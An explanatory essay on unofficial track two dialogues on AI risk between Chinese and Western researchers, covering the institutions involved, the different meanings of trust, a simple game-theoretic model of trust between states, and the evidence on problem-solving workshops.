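# Unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western AI researchers: when it builds trust, and whether advocacy ties damage it

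## Unofficial channels between Chinese and Western AI researchers

Since the late 2010s, scientists, former officials and policy experts from China and the West have been meeting outside government channels to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some talks concern weapons that pick their own targets, and others concern AI systems that could help a terrorist make a pathogen or that people could no longer control. Diplomats call these meetings track two. Organisers hope that participants will trust each other enough to speak usefully, and that some of what they say will reach decision-makers. Sceptics, some of them in government, doubt that outsiders can do much. People also disagree about whether a dialogue loses its appearance of neutrality, and the trust that goes with it, when its organisers have ties to groups that campaign for a particular AI policy.

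Both questions depend on who is in the room and on whose behalf, and on the Chinese side that takes some explaining.

### The three tracks

Track one is ordinary diplomacy, in which officials act on their governments' instructions and can make agreements that commit their states. The Biden administration held one such meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China in the earlier talks, supported by the science and industry ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United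 States.

The term "track two" comes from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the magazine Foreign Policy written with Americans and Russians in mind. Davidson and Montville used it to mean "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is open-minded and strategically optimistic, and they assumed that a conflict eases when someone appeals to the ordinary human capacity to respond to good will. Joseph Montville, who worked at the State Department when he wrote the article, came to think this view rather simple. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), he set beside it a fuller account from 1987, in which track two helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without the pressure to bargain, but is in no way a substitute for official diplomacy, or track one. In that account, track two also includes educating opinion at home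 so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace, which Montville considered the most neglected part. A track two dialogue that addresses the public, for example by publishing a joint warning, is therefore consistent with the original idea.

Writers on AI mostly define track two dialogue by its structure, without the psychological element. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines track two as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups. IAPS uses "track 1.5" for contacts that are also unofficial but involve some government officials, who by convention attend in a private capacity. One example is the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that people from Chinese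 government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere, and that the agenda included AI and trade.

The border between track 1.5 and track two may not be firm. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, which draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, says that both sides expect each other to brief their governments afterwards, even when no official was present, and that a track two dialogue may have to be track 1.5 in practice to work. Founders Pledge is a philanthropic adviser that has made or advised on grants to several of these dialogues.

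### Conferences, lobbying and back channels

In a track two dialogue, a small group privately discusses a problem between countries. The convener, meaning the person or organisation that calls, funds or facilitates the dialogue, chooses members partly for whom they can reach later. At an academic conference, by contrast, people present their own research to almost anyone who registers, and the papers are published afterwards. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several track two meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people at these meetings can discuss sensitive issues more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

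Off-the-record talks can produce public documents, such as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Open conferences can also advance political ideas. The first public sign that China might set up its own AI safety institute came from a conference panel.

Track two dialogue is hard to separate from lobbying. A lobbyist wants a particular decision, usually from his own government, while a track two participant is supposed to be exploring a problem with the other side. But Founders Pledge explains the value of dialogues by comparing them to what political scientists call a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists do research and drafting for legislators who already agree with them but lack the staff. It treats track two as a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do preparatory work that diplomats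 have no time for. Founders Pledge also thinks the strongest case for funding dialogues is that they can get busy officials in several countries to worry about a danger they had overlooked, an argument organisers seldom put in print. A funder with that aim has something in common with a campaigner, even if the participants are only exploring a problem.

Track two dialogue differs from a secret back channel, through which a government sends its own messages and hides the fact that it is talking. Track two participants carry no government instructions, and their dialogues are usually public knowledge, though what they say is private. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about what comes out. Governments can still use these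 dialogues. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that her side used track two meetings to float ideas for resuming the talks before negotiating through formal channels. Track two temporarily served as something close to a back channel for that purpose. An unofficial process can also become official. Montville's example is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began with a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended in full official diplomacy.

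The label "unofficial" reliably means that nobody present can commit a government. It is a much weaker guide to whether governments are listening or have influenced what participants say.

### The channels that exist

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 track two dialogues on AI between China and the West. *AI Policy in China* (2024), by Concordia staff member Kwan Yee Ng, describes Concordia as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. In May 2024, Concordia had counted eight dialogues since 2022, including track 1.5 meetings, and only two focused on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The higher figure probably reflects growth, though the two counts may not cover the same things, and Concordia itself convenes safety discussions. There are roughly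 five kinds of channel.

**Scientists' dialogues.** The best-known dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings held since 2023. IDAIS publishes joint statements on catastrophic risks. One of its main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science. Because such meetings were still new in 2023, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, looked for best practices in research on comparable past events and in the literature on track two diplomacy.

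Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened a national-security dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, in a 2025 Brookings transcript. A second series covers military AI in more technical detail, including how armed forces should test autonomous weapons, and met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Founders Pledge, which paid for a session of what appears to be the same series, names the organisers as the non-governmental group INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

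Wider policy dialogues cover AI as one subject among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of the committee's digital-economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs an economics dialogue that also covers AI. These groups have more experience with US–China relations than with machine learning.

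Much less is public about company-level talks. The Financial Times reported on meetings in Geneva in 2023 between people from American AI companies and Chinese experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* later recommended that international industry consortia either bring Chinese companies into their existing dialogues or open separate ones with them, for example on how to label the origin of AI-generated content. This suggests that regular company channels were not already in place. Some Chinese companies have joined the scientists' channel instead. IAPS notes that the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing had corporate signatories.

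**Multinational expert syntheses** are joint assessments of the science rather than talks between two national sides. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Liu and Yuan (2026), who wrote about it for Chinese readers from Fudan University in Shanghai. Governments supported the work, but the report states that it does not necessarily represent their views. Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher, sat on the advisory panel of the 2025 edition, and Ng of Concordia was one of its writers. Singapore's government organised two similar scientific exchanges, in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second produced Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Calling any of these projects track two is a stretch,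 because governments sponsor them openly and there is no dispute to work through. They are included here because they give Chinese and Western researchers a common text. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Bengio's report in May 2026 when it argued that managing AI risk had become a global issue.

### Who sits on the Chinese side

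A few institutions appear repeatedly in these dialogues, chiefly Tsinghua University. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the partner of Brookings. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, leads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chaired the advisory body to the science ministry that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the rule that AI must always remain under human control. Xi Jinping has praised the scientific work of Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, in a public letter.

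None of the three speaks for the government, but Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national ones. Academics are also among the main routes by which policy ideas reach the leadership, according to Singer and colleagues. Advising ministers is close to being part of a professor's job at Tsinghua, while in Britain or the United States it is extra work.

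The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works much like a safety institute for the city's government and appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, and in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. His case shows that a Chinese participant can have ties to the state and also sign a Western group's public appeal.

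The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is barely separate from the government. It is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the agencies that supported the official talks with Washington. AI Safety in China describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and the safety commitments of Chinese companies. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of a standards group whose other vice-chairs include someone from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry (AI Safety in China). The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and used the group's first meeting to call for more international cooperation, such as mutual recognition of evaluation results.

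These bodies come together in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It grew out of the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies meant to test advanced models. Several well-placed Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues date the first open sign to June 2024, when Chinese panellists at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference responded enthusiastically to remarks by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. In July a plenum of the Communist Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system among its goals for the next five years. Some people took this as encouragement, though it did not clearly mean an institute, and competing groups began to position themselves. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming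 to represent the Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an announcement.

CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event that Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted at the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Singer and colleagues were surprised that it also includes a second body under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has an arm in the military industry and little record on AI. The center's previous international work includes track two dialogues on the digital economy.

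CnAISDA's relationship to the state remains unclear. Fu Ying, whom its website does not mention, wrote that it had government support but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In June 2025 they could find no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. All this fits their conclusion that its main job was to represent China abroad. It has since gained some domestic role. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese companies renewed the safety commitments that CAICT had coordinated under CnAISDA's auspices in July 2025, though DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first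 round, was absent.

The British institute is a government organisation, so if its staff met CnAISDA, the talks would be track one on the British side. It would be hard to say whether they were also track one on the Chinese side.

### What "unofficial" means on each side

"Unofficial" has two meanings that people tend to conflate. It can mean that participants have no mandate to speak for their government, or that they are independent of it. Ryan Hass of Brookings uses the second meaning in the 2026 podcast with Edelman, where he describes track two as dialogue between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. Most of the Chinese institutions above would count as unofficial in the first sense, but few would in the second. AI Safety in China makes the same distinction in its summary of what scholars at CISS, Fudan and elsewhere wrote around Trump's visit in May 2026, noting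 that their views are not official policy but help shape the domestic debate. The scholars' priorities also differed. Xiao Qian of CISS wanted narrow technical exchanges, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan emphasised reciprocity and a place for developing countries.

Unofficial talks can be hard to tell apart from official ones in practice. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the party line in the formal sessions, and speak more freely over drinks. A former senior US official who described the military AI series to DefenseScoop recalled a remark by "a Chinese official" in what everyone was calling a track two meeting. He may have been speaking loosely, but if a regular participant in these talks uses the word that way, the label does little to distinguish these talks from official ones.

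Western participants also have government ties. Kahl and Beran held senior posts under President Biden. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and a veteran of the military series, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team went over its plans with Pentagon officials and was due to discuss the outcome with them afterwards. The former senior official said that people like him and Shanahan can debrief old colleagues over a beer, and he took it for granted that someone on the Chinese side was gathering information on the Americans.

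Participants on both sides report back to their governments, but their ties to government differ. Western participants' ties are mostly personal. They rest on former jobs and networks of colleagues, and they weaken when an administration loses interest, which some participants told NPR has happened under Trump. Chinese participants' ties are built into their employers, which should make access steadier and public dissent harder, although individuals vary a good deal on both sides. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when American scientists at times knew the risks in detail but were far from policymaking, while their Soviet counterparts knew less and had better access.

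The Western side also includes AI scientists and safety researchers, many of whom have never worked in government. They sit in some of the same dialogues as the former officials and seem to expect more from them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people active in track two work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for an intergovernmental dialogue. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. The track two group was more optimistic on nearly all the topics. This is weak evidence, because Kimmel asked only thirteen people, whom he found through his own contacts and their referrals. The track two group may know things about the current talks that the former officials do not, or the former officials may be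 less optimistic because they have seen more talks fail.

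## What trust means in an unofficial dialogue

People may disagree about how much these dialogues can achieve partly because they use the word "trust" for at least four different things. Two participants trust each other if each believes the other will argue honestly and keep confidences. Participants trust the organisers if they believe the organisers will not leak their remarks, bias the agenda or use their names for some other purpose. Two governments trust each other if each expects the other to show restraint even where it cannot fully check. People also use the word when one side does not trust the other but relies on its self-interest, because it expects cooperation to benefit both. *Building Trust in Peace Mediation*, an evidence review from the United States Institute of Peace, lists several of the same relationships and adds trust between the leaders of one side and their own constituents.

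One kind of trust does not automatically produce another. A Chinese professor and a retired American general can come to trust each other over many years even as relations between their governments worsen. Personal trust also comes most easily between people who already agree, and those people may have little influence. In *The Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process and Its Vicissitudes*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman describes how Israelis and Palestinians for years avoided each other's legitimate representatives and looked for more congenial people, who had little or no standing in their own community. Western safety researchers could repeat this mistake by seeking out Chinese scientists who share their worries but whom nobody in Beijing consults, though the Tsinghua figures in the main AI dialogues hardly fit that description.

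An advocacy tie most directly affects trust in the convener. If a campaign group pays for a meeting, participants have reason to wonder what the convener wants from it, but no new reason to doubt each other or each other's governments.

### Working trust

Kelman, who taught at Harvard, spent more than three decades bringing politically influential Israelis and Palestinians together in private workshops. In *Building trust among enemies* (Kelman, 2005), he described a dilemma facing anyone who organises such meetings. Enemies will not enter a peace process without some trust in each other, but they need the process to create that trust. His answer was to start with small commitments that require very little trust, and to expand them as each side reassures the other.

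Kelman had a modest kind of trust in mind. In another article, *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, he defines working trust as "a pragmatic trust in the other's interest in achieving and maintaining peace". It differs from interpersonal trust, which is confidence in the other person. A participant can have working trust in someone he dislikes, as long as he thinks that person's side has its own reasons for wanting a solution.

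Kelman contrasts this with a settlement, in which each side gets what its power allows and the agreement lasts only as long as somebody monitors it. With working trust, he thinks, an agreement no longer depends entirely on surveillance. But he warns that the old distrust remains alongside the new attitude and can return in full force if circumstances change. Working trust can become personal trust, but only gradually, as each people stops treating the denial of the other as part of its own identity.

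That last stage has little to do with AI, since neither China nor the United States defines itself by denying that the other is a nation. But the AI case is harder in another way, because Israeli and Palestinian negotiators were at least trying to end their conflict, while the American and Chinese governments both intend to keep competing. The interest that each side has to believe in is therefore narrower than peace, and might be avoiding one kind of accident.

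Small commitments can leave each side unsure of the other's ultimate intentions, as Kelman's account of the Oslo process shows. The two sides signed an interim agreement in 1993 without committing themselves to a final outcome, and each kept other options open. Their fears grew as the final agreement came closer, and the process broke down in 2000. By then majorities on both sides supported a two-state solution, but they suspected that the other side's concessions were a temporary manoeuvre.

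### The trust game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled the problem mathematically, most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Wheeler (2008) reports that Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate with you than exploit your cooperation, and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit you. Trust in this sense is a probability, so one can ask how high it has to be.

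Suppose that two countries each decide whether to hold back on some dangerous line of AI development or to race. A trustworthy country is one that prefers mutual restraint to everything else, including a race that it alone is running. Its payoffs might be these (the numbers are illustrative):

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

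An untrustworthy country always races, because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever the other country does. A trustworthy country cannot tell which type it faces. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other country being trustworthy, and assume for now that a trustworthy opponent will hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

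If exploitation is worse, so that a country which holds back alone gets −2 instead of 0, holding back is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, and the threshold rises to 3/4. Two trustworthy countries that each put the other's trustworthiness at 0.6 would both hold back in the first version and both race in the second, even though they want the same thing in both. Someone who thinks a few months' lead in AI could be decisive is in effect playing the second version, and will require much more trust than someone who thinks a lost lead can be made up.

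In general, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a country gains by holding back instead of racing when its opponent is trustworthy, and *b* is what it loses by holding back when its opponent is untrustworthy. In the first version, *a* and *b* are both 1. In the second, *b* is 3.

**How beliefs change.** A country can revise its estimate when the other side does something that the two types do at different rates. Take a prior belief of 0.4, and an act that 80% of trustworthy countries would perform but only 30% of untrustworthy ones, perhaps opening a sensitive computing facility to foreign inspectors. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

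(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

That is above the threshold of 1/2 but below 3/4. If the other side had the opportunity and did not take it, the belief drops to 0.16. A friendly statement that both types make equally often leaves the belief at 0.4, no matter how warm it is or how often they repeat it.

A costly signal is informative because untrustworthy countries find it less worthwhile to send. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. If both types would take the same risks, the signal is no more informative than a friendly statement.

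Trust can also accumulate through Kelman's small steps. A second act like the first, if it counts as fresh evidence, raises the belief from 0.64 to 0.83, which passes even the stricter threshold. But a very small step is easy for any country to take. If 80% of trustworthy countries and 70% of untrustworthy ones would take it, the belief rises only from 0.4 to 0.43, and passing 3/4 would take twelve such steps in a row. A step has to be small enough that a distrustful government will risk it and large enough that a cheating one would hesitate, and there may be no such step.

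The model treats each country as a single player of one of two types. In reality, a company can race while its government would like to hold back, and a new administration can change the country's type. The model also has the players choose between two actions only once, simultaneously. If they met repeatedly, fear of retaliation could make even an untrustworthy country cooperate, so there could be cooperation without trust. Nobody knows the true values of the 80% and 30% figures either. An analyst in Washington who thinks Beijing would open the facility anyway, for show, would reasonably learn nothing from seeing it opened.

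The model also assumes that a trustworthy opponent will hold back, but it may not, because it has the same doubts. Suppose one side's belief that its opponent is trustworthy has reached 0.64, but a trustworthy opponent would hold back only 70% of the time. The chance that the opponent holds back is then about 0.45, and racing is again the better choice, even in the first version of the game. Each side needs to trust the other and to know that the other trusts it. Conversation might help with this more than with anything else in the model.

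The game treats its players as governments, and this is its most important simplification for unofficial dialogue. A professor or a former official cannot open a facility or halt a training run. He can take a personal risk, such as criticising his own government's policy in front of foreigners, and his listeners may reasonably conclude that he is honest. They learn much less about his government, and how much they learn depends on how closely it chose or instructed him. Prepared statements in formal sessions are uninformative for the same reason as the friendly statement in the game, because a participant would read them out whatever he or his government intended.

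Yoder and Haynes (2020) note that there is little direct evidence on how benign states come to trust each other, so they tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. However, people playing for stakes set by an experimenter are in a quite different situation from ministries deciding about weapons.

Some theorists object that Kydd's model does not describe trust. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, argues that a purely self-interested actor will never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, so trusting a person has to mean expecting him to give up a gain he could have had. Kydd's trustworthy country gives up nothing, because it prefers mutual restraint anyway. Hollis may well be right about friendship or promises, but Kydd's less demanding notion seems good enough for governments, and it has the advantage that one can say what would count as evidence for it. It is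 also close to Kelman's working trust, since both are beliefs about what the other side wants.

On either view, trust can be mistaken. Kydd argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. If so, a dialogue that built Americans' trust in the Soviet Union in 1950 would have done harm. A good dialogue makes beliefs more accurate, which sometimes makes people more suspicious.

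### Mutual interest without trust

The organizers of the longest-running AI dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, say it does not depend on trust. Speaking for Brookings in July 2026, R. David Edelman said the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and that the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues. Both governments fear stumbling into a war that neither intends, and they fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Edelman compared this to the Cold War, when American and Soviet representatives could sometimes meet to discuss national security.

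E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, as saying that the real question is whether an agreement would leave both sides better off, not whether to trust the man across the table. Barak led the Israeli side at Camp David in 2000, where the Oslo process failed. According to Kelman's account of the two publics, a mutually beneficial deal was not enough, because each side also had to believe that the other saw its interest in the same way and would continue to.

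Kelman calls that belief working trust, so Edelman's slogan contradicts him less than it appears to. Edelman says that the governments lack confidence in each other's good faith but that both have their own reasons to avoid disaster. Someone who acts on the second assumption already has a little of what Kelman and Kydd mean by trust.

But the Brookings conversation is mainly evidence of an interest in talking, which is different from an interest in restraint. A government that meant to race would also want to send people to such meetings, to learn what its rival fears and to look responsible. Attendance is therefore weak evidence about intentions, even after seven years. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology is moving faster than the government can keep up. Governments do not usually like to admit this, so it is stronger evidence than a courtesy would be, and it suggests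 that China is worried about AI. But a worried government might just as well speed up, so we still don't know whether China would hold back if the United States did.

Trust between the governments was not a condition of the dialogue, because the talks began and continued without it, and there is no sign that the talks have produced it. They probably have produced some trust among the participants. It is hard to imagine the same people meeting for seven years without some of them coming to believe that their counterparts want to avoid a catastrophe, and without that belief they would have little reason to be candid. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, described progress as jagged, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. Slowly growing trust could explain that pattern, but so could a change in the political climate or a better choice of topic. Nobody in the conversation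 offers a measure of trust before and after the talks.

Both speakers are American and have a stake in the dialogue. They may also have reasons to play down trust, since fewer people in Washington would listen to an American who said he trusted Beijing.

Even strong personal trust might not reach the governments. Wheeler's later book *Trusting Enemies* argues that leaders of rival states can come to trust each other personally and so overcome the difficulty of showing peaceful intent. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* point out that only one of his three cases ended in such a bond and an agreement. The leaders he studied could also give orders to a state, which participants in track two dialogues cannot do.

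The trust game suggests why mutual interest might nonetheless allow considerable progress on some subjects, since cooperation depends on the payoffs as well as on belief. Where the danger is a terrorist with a pathogen, neither country gains much by neglecting precautions that the other is taking. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 2 to 0, the threshold for cooperation drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and a government with a belief of 0.4 will cooperate without any new reassurance. Monitoring has a similar effect. If it catches cheating early enough that the victim gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/3. States seem to know that they can cooperate without much trust if they limit what they could lose. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, finds that most of Europe's microstates do not trust their larger partners but hedge, for example by insisting on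 opt-out clauses.

In the game, an untrustworthy country can easily join an arrangement that is easy to leave, so hedging makes joining weak evidence of trustworthiness. The philosophical article *Terms of Trust* goes further and argues that guarantees, incentives and sanctions are not trust and might even get in the way of it. Hedging may still be worthwhile for two nuclear powers. It also gives unofficial experts work that does not require anyone to think well of anyone else. Although they cannot vouch for their governments, they can work out what a government could check and how soon it would notice if the other side cheated.

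## Problem-solving workshops and the evidence for their effects

Kelman relied on problem-solving workshops, rather than contact alone, to build working trust between enemies. In these workshops, a few people from each side analyse their conflict together in private instead of bargaining over it. Social scientists guide the talks and choose the setting, agenda and ground rules to encourage analysis, as Kelman and Cohen explained in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (1976). Researchers have rarely tested such workshops directly. Most of the firm evidence comes from experiments on ordinary contact between hostile groups, in settings such as classrooms and sports teams. It is unclear how far the results apply to professors and retired generals discussing AI.

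### How a workshop runs

The organisers look for people who have influence at home but do not speak for their government. Nadim Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000), mentions heads of think tanks, senior journalists, former high-ranking officials and senior academics. He is a psychologist who ran Israeli–Palestinian workshops with Kelman and has also criticised the field. A typical workshop has four to eight participants from each side.

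Before the two sides meet, the facilitators hold a separate session with each. Members of each side get to know each other, hear the ground rules and can air disagreements they would rather not show the adversary. Under the ground rules, nobody may tell outsiders who said what, and nobody has to agree to anything. Participants are supposed to talk to each other, not to the audience at home, and when they start arguing about who is to blame, the facilitators try to steer them back to analysis.

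In the joint sessions, each side first describes its people's needs and fears, which any solution would have to address. The other side asks questions until it understands these concerns, but it does not have to accept them. The group then looks for ideas that would meet both sets of needs. After that, participants discuss political constraints, such as public opinion or rival parties, and what each side could do to make a good idea easier for the other to adopt. Kelman left constraints until late because people who start with them tend to dismiss ideas before anyone has developed them.

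In a workshop on safety tests for the most advanced AI models, the American participants might say they fear a secret Chinese project, and the Chinese participants might say they fear that foreign inspectors would steal their designs. The group would look for a test that reveals dangerous capabilities without exposing a model's design, then discuss how each country's security services would probably respond to it.

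Organisers differ in how deeply they explore participants' feelings. Some workshops deal with private anxieties and forgiveness, and others with how the people in the room treat each other. Kelman's deal mainly with the conflict between the participants' two societies, and he and Rouhana wanted trust in the room because it makes that political discussion more productive. Rouhana says that even colleagues in the same tradition put more weight on personal experiences and emotion, and he complains that the term "problem-solving workshop" covers activities with little in common. This variety makes it hard to say what a successful workshop is evidence for.

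### From London to the continuing workshop

Kelman acknowledges in *Applying a Human Needs Perspective to the Practice of Conflict Resolution* (1990) that he took the approach from John Burton, a former head of Australia's foreign ministry who was teaching in London. In 1965 Burton brought together people from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore while Indonesia was waging an undeclared war on Malaysia. In his model, decision-makers chose the participants, who were to find a solution and report it back to them, so his meetings were closer to official diplomacy than Kelman's later ones. The war ended in 1966, but Indonesia had new leaders by then, and nobody can say how much the London meetings contributed.

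Leonard Doob, a psychologist at Yale, relied more on techniques for making group members confront their own behaviour. In 1969 he took Ethiopians, Kenyans and Somalis to a hotel in the Italian Alps to discuss their countries' border disputes, and in 1972 he brought Catholics and Protestants from Belfast to Stirling in Scotland. The Stirling workshop caused a bitter controversy. In a 1974 article, critics called it a "destructive application of group techniques to a conflict", and Doob and his colleagues defended it in the same journal. Rouhana cites the controversy as a warning that meetings between adversaries can have the opposite of the intended effect.

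Kelman's early Israeli–Palestinian workshops were single events meant to teach each side about the other's political needs and constraints. From 1990 to 1993 he and Rouhana ran a continuing workshop for high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians to work out new ideas and pass them on to leaders and the public. The Israelis included members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister. At the time, Israel refused to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization and Israeli law prohibited meetings with its representatives, but the Palestinians would take part only with the organisation's explicit approval and with one of its members present. Rouhana describes the meetings as confidential but not secret, because participants obtained whatever political clearance they needed and reported back to policymakers. Kelman later argued that this work had helped prepare the Oslo Accords, though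 Rouhana finds no clear empirical evidence for that.

### What each step is supposed to do

Rouhana advises organisers to state, in testable form, how their methods are meant to change the participants and how those changes are meant to affect the conflict. Here is one way to do that for what happens inside a workshop.

| Step | Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private setting | People speak more candidly when nobody can quote them | They say the same things in the room as in public |
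| Exchange of needs and fears | Candid talk gives each side a more accurate picture of the other's concerns | Afterwards they describe those concerns no better than similar people who stayed at home |
| Revised image of the other side | Participants come to see the other side as varied, and as having its own reasons to want a solution | Their views stay the same, or change back within months |
| New options | People who understand both sides' needs find ideas that neither side would have found alone | Judges who do not know where the ideas came from rate them no higher than each side's own proposals |

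Researchers have tested these claims very unevenly. Nearly all the experiments concern the revised image, which they usually measure as warmth or tolerance. The AI dialogues provide a little evidence on candour, and it is mixed. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in private sessions, which suggests that confidentiality alone does not produce candour. The evidence on new options is only anecdotal, but Rouhana proposed an experiment that could improve on it. Researchers would give each group two 90-minute sessions on political needs, sensitivity training, forgiveness or negotiating technique, and then compare how well the groups reached agreements that served both sides.

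### What experiments on contact have found

The closest thing to a direct test of a workshop comes from Sri Lanka, where Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop with two control groups. A year later, the participants showed more empathy for members of the other ethnic group. This is encouraging because a year is long enough for the good feeling from a pleasant trip to wear off. But empathy differs from working trust, since someone can feel for people on the other side and still think their leaders would break any agreement.

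A series of workshops for Arab and Jewish high school students in Israel gave less encouraging results. Each year from 1984 to 1988, Bargal and Bar compared participants with students who had not attended. According to Rouhana, attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others, and Bargal and Bar suspected that political events mattered more than the workshops. They also thought that their questionnaires had missed some of the change.

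Far more research exists on contact between groups in general than on workshops. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when members of two groups meet as equals and pursue common goals, especially if law, custom or the authorities support it. Organizers of problem-solving workshops try to create much the same conditions for a few days. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) reports that Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found an average improvement in attitudes of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 67th percentile. Contact seemed to improve attitudes to the other group as a whole, and even to groups that had not taken part. But most of the studies had not assigned people to contact at random, so some participants may have sought it out because they were already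 tolerant.

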